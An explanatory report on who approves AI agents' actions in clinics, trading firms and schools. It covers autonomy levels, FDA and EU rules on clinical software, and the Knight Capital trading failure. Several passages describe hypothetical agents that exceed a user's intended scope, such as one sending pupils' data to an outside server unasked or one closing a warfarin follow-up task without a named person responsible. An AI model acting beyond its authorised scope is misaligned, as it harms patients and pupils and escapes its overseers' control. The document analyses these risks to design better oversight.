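# Who must approve what before an AI agent acts in healthcare, finance and education

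## What AI agents do in clinics, trading firms and schools, and where approval can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps with tools or data on someone's behalf, rather than only producing text on request. Agents can now search a patient's record, send orders to a stock exchange and prepare material for a class. Medicine, finance and teaching had rules about who must approve what long before AI. Doctors sign prescriptions, brokers limit what a trader may buy or sell, and teachers are responsible for what they hand out. Hospitals, firms and schools now have to fit agents into those rules. A person or software can approve an agent once, before it starts work, or approve each action. It matters a great deal whether approval comes before a mistake becomes hard to undo, and that point varies with the kind of work.

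### Three tasks from input to effect

Before a physician sees a patient with new breathlessness, the clinic's software searches the electronic health record and condenses selected notes, test results and medicines into a page for the physician to read. The physician then examines the patient, decides on a likely cause and may write a prescription. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical summary that reads fluently but omits a recent change of medication and presents several unlikely diagnoses as one coherent story. The physician can catch the omission by checking the medication list before prescribing, but correcting the summary is too late once the patient has taken a drug that clashes with the missing one. If the clinic files the summary in the record, it may also influence later clinicians or other agents, as *Recoverability-Centered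 Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) points out.

Suppose a trading firm wants to sell 50,000 shares before the market closes, at no less than $20 each and no faster than 5,000 shares every ten minutes. An agent follows prices and volumes, divides the block into small orders and sends them to an exchange. The firm can cancel an order until it is matched with a buyer. After that, the sale binds both sides, and exchanges reverse completed trades only in narrow circumstances. The agent can therefore make dozens of hard-to-undo sales in an afternoon, sometimes a fraction of a second after releasing an order. Someone who reviews the trades that evening can explain a bad sale or buy the shares back at the market price at that time.

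In the third task, a teacher asks for a worksheet on adding fractions, with an easier version for four pupils who have fallen behind. The agent looks up the course plan and the four pupils' recent results, writes the questions and an answer key, and puts a draft on the class page, hidden until the teacher publishes it. If the key contains a wrong method, the teacher can fix it easily before the lesson, or afterwards with some reteaching. Marks are harder to take back once the school has reported them to parents. Sharing the pupils' data is also hard to undo, and it may happen before the teacher sees the draft. If the agent sent the four names and scores to an outside company's server while preparing the worksheet, editing the worksheet does not bring them back.

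Liu and Liu, of West China Hospital and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, distinguish reversibility, whether an action can be undone, from recoverability, whether the situation can be put right. An irreversible action can leave good options open, as when the trading firm buys its shares back at a tolerable loss, while a reversible one can do lasting damage if its effects are hard to notice or nobody is clearly responsible for noticing them. Liu and Liu divide the remaining room for correction in a patient's care into biological (whether the body can still respond to treatment), operational (whether staff can reach the patient and act in time) and epistemic (whether there is enough reliable information to see that something is wrong) parts. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated these as clinical measures. Even so, the distinction between reversibility and recoverability is more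 useful for deciding where an approval belongs than asking whether the software has an undo button.

### What counts as an agent

Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether a system that needs human approval can count as one. Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms under the securities regulator, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as systems that complete tasks "autonomously, without human intervention". Read strictly, that would exclude any system that waits for human approval. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, instead identifies agents by their planning towards a goal, use of tools and adjustment to intermediate results, and treats human oversight as a safeguard that deployers add. The second approach is better here because it leaves open how much approval an agent needs. By that standard, software that searches the record, decides which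 documents matter and fetches a missing test result is an agent, but a chatbot that condenses notes a physician has pasted into it is not.

Many products are close to that line. Only 12 of the 58 sources in the review *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* evaluated systems with clearly agentic capabilities. AI in general is used far more widely than agents are. In 2026, 81% of US physicians told the American Medical Association that they use AI at work, about double the 2023 level, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) found that early agents mostly do administrative work. Duke Health, for instance, plans to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling requests and connect patients to clinical trials, according to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*. Some products are already more involved in care. The handbook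 chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a tool from the records company Epic that searches clinical data and fills in sets of orders in advance, as well as inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients. In finance, firms are beginning to explore several types of agents, including ones that execute trades, according to Ruppert.

Ardic found relatively few prospective tests of clinical agents in routine care; most of the evidence comes from technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work. Liu and Liu cite several benchmarks, including PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks in health records, on which the best system succeeded on 46%. On PatientAgentBench, which they also cite, agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% on the quality of triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. An automatic check for task completion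 alone would have passed nearly all of that work.

### Four kinds of control

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, firm or school. The deployer can combine four kinds of control.

Approval before use is a one-time permission from a regulator or deployer. Pan and colleagues propose that a hospital committee approve each tool for a particular workflow and set the local tests it must pass. A regulator must first clear some clinical software, depending on what the law counts as a medical device.

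Task scope is the stated set of tasks, data, tools, people and amounts that an agent must stay within. In the share sale, the scope is one stock, a total, a lowest price and a pace. A pre-trade control, an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches a trading venue, can enforce part of this scope. Ruppert warns of agents that exceed a user's "actual or intended scope and authority", but intentions are harder to turn into software. A computer can compare an order with a $20 floor, but it cannot as easily tell that the trader would have wanted to stop selling when bad news about a different company unsettled the market.

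Approval of each action requires a named person to consent to a particular action or output before it takes effect. Sign-off is the recorded act of accepting an output after reviewing it. This record can be misleading because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. A reviewer with this bias leaves the same signature as a careful one. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of published studies, states that required signatures document a checkpoint, but effective control also requires information, time, competence, independence and a practical ability to stop the process.

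In retrospective review, a person checks an agent's actions after they have taken effect. This doesn't delay the actions, and it can reveal patterns that no single action would show, but it can't prevent the first harm to a patient or the first bad trade.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each reply before it is sent, the agent saves little work. If the leader only reviews general patterns from time to time, small misjudgements can add up to serious harm before anyone notices. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose putting more of the human effort before and after the action. The person in charge writes down rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back, then inspects the logs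 and revises those instructions for the next round.

This argument fits the share sale well, since no trader could usefully read every small order. It is weaker for the patient summary, which a physician has to read anyway in order to use it. Approving each *consequential* action is also much less demanding than approving each step. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, where it does most good, and warns against adding it as a nominal final review. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on kidney medicine, similarly calls for thresholds that separate the actions an agent may carry out automatically from those that need a clinician's confirmation and those it must escalate. The hard part is then choosing the thresholds, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests basing them on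 reversibility and consequence.

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations for decisions about care. As such software begins to act, the term covers very different amounts of authority. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels to distinguish them. The table illustrates these levels using warfarin, a blood-thinning medicine that requires regular blood tests.

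| Level | Name | Example with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays recent test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the new prescription, and a clinician releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It moves a blood test to a new date under an agreed protocol, without asking anyone |
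| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It adjusts tests and doses over months as the patient's condition changes |

A level applies to one task and one action within a given workflow, so a single product can be at several levels at once. Epic's tool would be at A0 when it retrieves data and at A2 when it fills in orders for a clinician to release. The level depends on who has authority to execute the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case.

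The first of the two boundaries Liu and Liu mark is between A1 and A2, where software begins to prepare actions that a computer system can carry out directly. At A1, a physician who receives advice still has to turn it into an order, which takes a little time and thought. At A2, the order is ready and the physician releases it with a click. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A hurried click can be explicit and specific, but it is much harder to establish that it is informed. If physicians release prepared orders without reading them, a system that is nominally A2 operates close to A3.

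At A3, unlike A2, the software no longer needs consent for each case. It acts within bounds that someone approved earlier, perhaps months before and with other patients in mind. Liu and Liu give an example of what can go wrong in their paper on recoverability. A patient on a stable dose of warfarin is travelling when a blood test falls due. Under a protocol that clinicians have approved, an agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder. If no named person is responsible for the postponed test, the patient may go on taking the drug with nobody checking its effect. No clinician was asked to approve this sequence of steps, though one who was asked might have noticed the problem. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence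 in dentistry* also puts the critical step from advice to delegated execution at its level 3.

The three opening tasks fall at different points on Liu and Liu's scale, which they designed for clinical software, so applying it to shares and worksheets is only an illustration. Summarizing the patient's record is A0, and any suggestion of causes for the breathlessness is A1. The share sale is A3 if the agent sends each small order by itself within the price and pace limits, and A2 if a trader must release every order. The worksheet is A2 because the teacher has to publish it. But the transfer of pupils' data used to make it is A3, because nobody consented to that particular transfer, and classifying the worksheet tool as a whole would miss this.

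A higher level does not always mean greater danger. The trading agent at A3 may be able to lose only a bounded sum, while a summary at A0 can lead a physician to prescribe the wrong drug. Pan and colleagues instead sort tasks mainly by clinical risk and ease of checking. Their tier 0 holds decisions that physicians must never delegate, such as chemotherapy dosing. Their tier 1 includes summarising a medication history, which they consider low-risk and easy to verify. Their own example of the missing medication change casts doubt on that placement, since omissions are the errors a reader is least likely to see. However, they ask the clinician to check for omissions, and they move a task to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete.

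Nobody has yet shown that different assessors would give the same system the same level, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of this. A hospital may reasonably keep a task at A1 or A2 permanently, and Liu and Liu do not present A4 as the goal.

### Who can approve

The American Medical Association published a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Industry groups have been writing such guidance while there is no federal regulation of agents.

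Several bodies may approve the same agent, and their approvals serve different purposes. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that in medicine, regulatory, institutional and professional approvals complement one another and none can replace the others. A regulator can judge whether a summarising tool is sound in general, but only someone checking a summary against the patient's record can tell whether it left out a medicine. Even with every approval, it may be unclear who must justify the choice of purpose, patients and acceptable trade-offs to the people affected. The table shows who may approve what in each sector, though the details vary by country and product.

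| Sector | Regulator | Deployer | Licensed professional | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Clears software that the law treats as a medical device | Hospital or clinic approves a tool for a workflow | Clinician signs off on a summary, order or message | Blocks or flags actions outside the agent's permissions |
| Trading | Sets rules for firms' controls and supervision | Firm approves the system and sets its limits | Trader or supervisor releases orders or halts the system | Rejects orders outside price or size limits |
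| Education | Sets rules on pupils' data and, in some places, approves teaching materials | School or district approves the tool | Teacher checks worksheets, feedback and marks | Filters content or withholds pupils' data |

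## When clinical software needs a regulator's clearance before use

A company may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, before it can sell the clinic's summarising tool in the United States, but only if the tool counts as a device. The legal definition covers software that its developer intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Many low-risk devices can go on sale without FDA review. Most moderate-risk devices need a clearance, for which the manufacturer usually shows that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices need a fuller approval.

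Congress narrowed the definition in 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes several kinds of software, including tools for a hospital's administration, as FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) explains. Paragraph (1)(E) deals with clinical decision support. It takes software out of device law only if the software meets all four of these criteria:

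1. The signal criterion: the developer does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body, such as a heart monitor.
2. The information criterion: its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
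3. The recommendation criterion: its purpose is to support a health professional, or give one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. The independent-review criterion: its purpose is to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the main account of how the agency interprets the statutory criteria. FDA issued this guidance on January 6, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may take another route that satisfies the statute. The criteria apply to each function of a product separately, so one function of a record system can be a device even if the rest of the system is not.

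### Which data make software a device

The signal criterion depends on what goes into the software. Software can stay outside device law if it works from medical information, such as a radiologist's written report or a potassium level in the patient's record. It cannot if it analyses an image, such as the scan behind the report, or a signal, such as the electrochemical response from which a laboratory instrument calculates the potassium level.

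Repeated measurements are harder to classify. FDA counts "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal as a pattern, so the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, while a single laboratory glucose result is information. In 2026 the agency added that vital signs taken at separate visits do not generally make a pattern by themselves. It acknowledges a continuum between the two categories and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings analyses a pattern, even if it finds those readings in the ordinary record. Interpreting a hospital patient's daily blood panel to suggest several options for intravenous fluids does not count as analysing a pattern. An agent that searches a whole record will find both kinds of data, and a summary that interprets a night of hourly oxygen readings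 would probably count as analysing a pattern.

FDA also loosened its reading of the information criterion. In 2022 it had limited "medical information about a patient" to what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, an FDA Law Blog commentary, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) wrote that it was "not at all clear" what that covered. Information can now qualify even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, as long as well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed studies or guidelines, support its relevance to care.

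### One recommendation or several

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that offered one specific output instead of a list of options failed the recommendation criterion and counted as a device. FDA treated a risk score for a particular disease the same way. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to always need a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense.

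FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA will regulate the second tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or uses genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency has not said how far beyond 24 hours the predicted event must be for the software to qualify for enforcement discretion.

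Software covered only by FDA's enforcement discretion is still legally a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's analysis, describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than FDA's text. Either way, the tool can be used without FDA review, but Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the agency can withdraw its discretion later. Software that meets all four criteria has firmer protection because its exemption comes from the statute.

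Covington also notes that FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This gap is serious because judging whether a patient has only one reasonable option is often the physician's job. A tool that wrongly discards alternatives presents its output in the same way as one that correctly finds none, and the developer initially decides which of these it has built.

### Time and information to check a recommendation

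FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion because a physician may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It cites automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared, and says this bias gets worse under time pressure. In its 2022 guidance, FDA had placed the limit on urgent uses under the recommendation criterion, where critics said the statute did not support it. Moving the limit has changed little in practice, according to Covington, and developers still have no definition of "time-critical".

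Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That is weak support, though researchers have since tested automation bias on clinicians directly. The stronger objection is that excluding urgent uses puts the most regulation on tools that could help when a delay can be fatal. FDA would presumably answer that clinicians also have the least chance to catch these tools' mistakes.

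For decisions that are not urgent, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain several things:

- what the tool is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, with a description of the data and the results of clinical studies;
- which facts about this patient bear on the recommendation, and which inputs are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

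Under the 2026 version, this should be provided at a level of detail that suits the user and avoids information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change because they consider the 2022 disclosures "virtually impossible to meet" and a threat to proprietary technology.

The standard still excludes some fairly well-documented products. One of FDA's examples is software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The label states the purpose, intended users and patient population, and the decision is not urgent. But FDA classes the software as a device because the physician cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer kept the training and validation data independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

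Large language models make this criterion difficult to apply. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that these models fail it. A model's explanation of its recommendation is another output and may not describe how the model reached the recommendation. A citation can be invented, or it can be real and fail to support the claim. This argument is convincing if the "basis" of a recommendation means the model's internal computation. But FDA's list mostly covers the inputs, the sources, the validation and the match between the patient and the evidence. A developer could supply much of that for a language model, for instance by linking each sentence of a summary to the note it came from. Such links would help a physician catch an invented statement but would do little to reveal an omission. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method that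 a developer might describe, and does not settle whether a language model can meet the criterion.

### One tool in five versions

Suppose the developer of the clinic's summarising tool adds to it step by step. The table gives the likely result under the 2026 guidance.

| What the tool does | Likely status | Deciding point | Closest example in FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarises notes for the physician | Not a device, if the physician can review the basis | Summaries can support a professional | "Patient data reports and summaries" |
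| (b) Adds treatment options | Not a device, on the same condition | A list leaves the choice to the physician | Treatment options for a patient with asthma |
| (c) Reads the scan itself | Device | It analyses a medical image | Ranked list of diagnoses from an image |
| (d) Warns of sepsis | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision | Alarm for stroke or sepsis |
| (e) Sends advice to the patient | Device, though FDA may not enforce the requirements | The user is not a professional | Insulin calculator for a patient with diabetes |

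The FDA names (a) and (d) almost word for word, and (c) follows directly from its examples. The sepsis warning is a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the record. According to the FDA, a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation can benefit from enforcement discretion, but a tool that also analyses the scan to produce those findings cannot.

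The result for (a) relies on more inference than the table suggests. FDA's detailed examples of summaries are software that recommends assessments before a patient goes home and software that gathers care instructions for discharge papers. Neither uses a language model to condense years of free-text notes. Such a tool may fall outside device law on other grounds, since FDA does not treat software that only displays or prints information as decision support. FDA has also described some documentation tools as administrative support, though Covington finds the scope of that category unclear.

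For (b), the patient's condition matters. The asthma example assumes that someone has already diagnosed the patient, whereas the patient in the clinic has new breathlessness with no known cause. A closer match is software that proposes possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which FDA places among its examples of enforcement discretion. But new breathlessness can be an emergency, such as a blood clot in the lung. If the developer intends the tool for patients who may need treatment within minutes, the tool is for urgent decisions and is therefore a device.

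Whether (e) is regulated as a device may depend on who sends the message. Advice that goes straight to the patient is not support for a professional. If the agent drafts the advice and the physician edits and releases it, the tool looks more like software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers, which FDA leaves outside device law. This is a guess, because the guidance contains no example of a drafted message. If it is right, having a person approve each action can change whether a product needs clearance before use. Under older policies, FDA also does not enforce device requirements for some patient software. General-purpose chatbots, which many people ask about their health, mostly operate outside device regulation, according to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, because their makers do not offer them as clinical tools.

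### Reactions to the 2026 guidance

Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He announced it at a consumer electronics show and said the agency needed to "adapt with the times", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). Industry had criticized the earlier version, as had the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, who argued that FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. Covington considers the new text helpful but not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since most of the old policies remain.

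FDA made the changes without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. They accept that the agency had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can do harm if not properly validated. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on January 7, the day after it issued the guidance, FDA also withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

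NarxCare, a product that gives patients a proprietary score for their risk from opioids, lends some support to the concern. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* reports that it reached clinicians without premarket review, and that a growing number of patients reportedly could not get pain treatment because of their scores. The article also raises doubts about whether clinicians can review the basis of the score. If they can't, NarxCare fails one of the four criteria for staying outside device law but has stayed outside it anyway. Developers ordinarily decide whether their own products meet these criteria, and nobody has to certify that decision before a hospital uses the software.

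### What a clearance settles

A clearance means that FDA has reviewed evidence for a particular product's use, as stated by its manufacturer, and found it sufficient. It does not establish that the tool works with one hospital's records or that the hospital's staff will notice mistakes. A tool outside device law has had no FDA review, so "not a device" should not reassure a hospital the way "cleared" might, and the hospital has to rely more on its own tests.

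A clearance often rests on limited clinical evidence. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on September 4, 2026. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 such devices authorised by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had no clinical performance study. Of the studies that were done, 8% were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. The same article reports that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This association does not prove that the missing studies caused the recalls, but a hospital has good reason to ask what kind of study supports a clearance.

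Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that liability for malfunctions and misread results is an issue whether or not FDA requires a review.

### Generative AI and agents

The four criteria describe software that displays, analyses, prints or recommends, not software that acts. An agent that issues a prescription by itself does more than support a professional's decision, so it seems unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. An agent that only books appointments, however, might qualify as administrative support. The January guidance does not cover AI-generated prescription renewals, which Utah has begun to allow under a state waiver.

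In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is not guidance and changes no policy. FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by what the function does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not address which functions are devices. FDA acknowledges that some agents may be devices and others not, and asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight.

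The paper's examples show how the two dimensions interact. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, FDA ranks autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software takes no action. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer does not make it less directive. FDA also suggests testing, among other abilities, whether agents stop for a human check before irreversible actions. Evidence that an agent seeks approval for individual actions would then count toward its approval before use.

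Narrow products can already get clearance. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the clinical steps. A reviewer can examine the protocol line by line, which is not possible with a model that chooses the treatment itself.

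FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that the change would save manufacturers money. The argument about changing models is sound, but patients would be exposed to some failures before anyone found them. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a 2026 opinion article in STAT, makes a related criticism of agents that work independently while people monitor them. It compares the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a pupil turns up at the office.

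The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

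### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Whether the Medical Device Regulation covers software depends mainly on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* sets out the test in the official guidance, which the EU's device coordination group revised in June 2025. To count as a medical device, software must do more than store or transmit data, must aim to benefit individual patients and must have a medical purpose. The regulation's Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa by default. The software moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From Class IIa upwards, an independent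 assessor called a notified body must examine the product before sale.

The US and EU differ most clearly on drug warnings. FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software outside device law, provided the clinician can review the basis for them. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving Philips France that software may be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that in 2025 Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions from a curated database of guidelines and literature, became the first of its kind to gain European certification, in Class IIb.

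It is less clear whether a tool that summarises notes needs clearance. Summarising is more than storage, so the tool's status depends on whether the manufacturer intends the summary to inform care or only to reduce paperwork. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* criticises this approach because the law classifies software by its stated purpose, even though the software's influence depends on how clinicians use it. For example, a physician who prescribes from an "administrative" summary relies on it as much as on a clinical one.

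The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, which can apply to AI in medical devices that need a notified body's review. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The device rules already apply.

Great Britain has its own device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. In April 2025, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance on AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It considered that a scribe that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but that one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is, and it expected summarising products to have at least Class I status.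 Class I is the lowest class, and a manufacturer of ordinary Class I software declares for itself that the product conforms and then registers it. So although this position looks much stricter than FDA's treatment of summaries, a summarising tool can still reach a clinic in England without any outside body having examined its performance. NHS England also expects the organisation that deploys a scribe to assess its clinical safety and data protection, which may matter more in practice than the device classification.

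### Transparency rules for American record software

Separate US rules cover some tools that FDA does not review. The federal office for health information technology certifies electronic record systems, and most hospitals use certified ones. From January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified systems that supply predictive decision support to give users 31 items of information about each tool. These included its intended use, the data behind it, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. The rule applied whether or not the tool was a medical device.

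These requirements cover only disclosure. No official judges whether the tool is good enough, so the hospital has to read the information and act on it. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital that relies on this information for its own approval would benefit from requiring it in the purchase contract, especially for software that no regulator has examined.

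## How a trading algorithm is approved before it goes live

In the European Union and the United States, a trading firm normally approves its own algorithms. Regulators oversee the firm, set rules for how it must test and control its systems, and can inspect its records or punish it later. But no official has to clear each algorithm the way the FDA clears some clinical software. Someone inside the firm would therefore approve the agent that sells 50,000 shares before it goes live.

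### Knight Capital's missed server

The main reason to take that internal approval seriously is what happened at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight's automated router divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, much as the agent in the share sale would. The firm had been preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which opened that day. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

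The missed eighth server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and it never retested the function. When retail orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the server sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

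Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the problem began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. This is convincing, since comparing eight servers is not hard. But such a check is narrower than the word "approval" suggests. A manager who approved the new code based on test results would have seen code that worked, as it did on seven servers. Nobody checked that all eight servers were running the approved code. Installing it in stages did not help much either, because the new function had no live retail orders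 to handle until the programme opened.

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule, in force since July 2011, requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market and requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In its initial assessment, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, either then or in later reviews. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data in live trading, and Knight had fixed only that problem.

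Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### Which systems count as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. These include whether and when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

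The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) interprets algorithmic trading broadly in a February 26 briefing for national regulators. Trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter other than the venue, even when a trader has to authorise every order before it goes out. ESMA reasons that the trader's consent does not change who or what chose the price or size. This interpretation covers the share-selling agent at both A2 and A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Under American device law, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can help keep the software outside regulation.

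ESMA's reading gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect, but it usefully prevents firms from escaping the testing rules by adding a button for a trader to click. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that an algorithm does not then execute the trade.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS still advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. CMS questions ESMA's inference that most firms trading on their own account probably trade algorithmically, because many investment firms have no direct connection to a trading venue.

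### From testing to annual review in the EU

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties. It is binding law, unlike ESMA's briefing.

| Step | What the firm must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Use set methods to show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it works in stressed markets | 5 |
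| Test environment | Run these tests separately from the live trading systems | 7 |
| Conformance testing | Check that the algorithm interacts correctly with the trading venue's systems | 6 |
| Authorisation | Have a person designated by senior management authorise deployment | 5 |
| Preset limits | Limit the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues | 8 |
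| Changes | Review material changes beforehand, authorise substantial updates, and record who made and who approved each material change | 5 and 11 |
| Annual self-assessment | Validate the algorithms and the approval process, and stress-test the systems | 9 and 10 |

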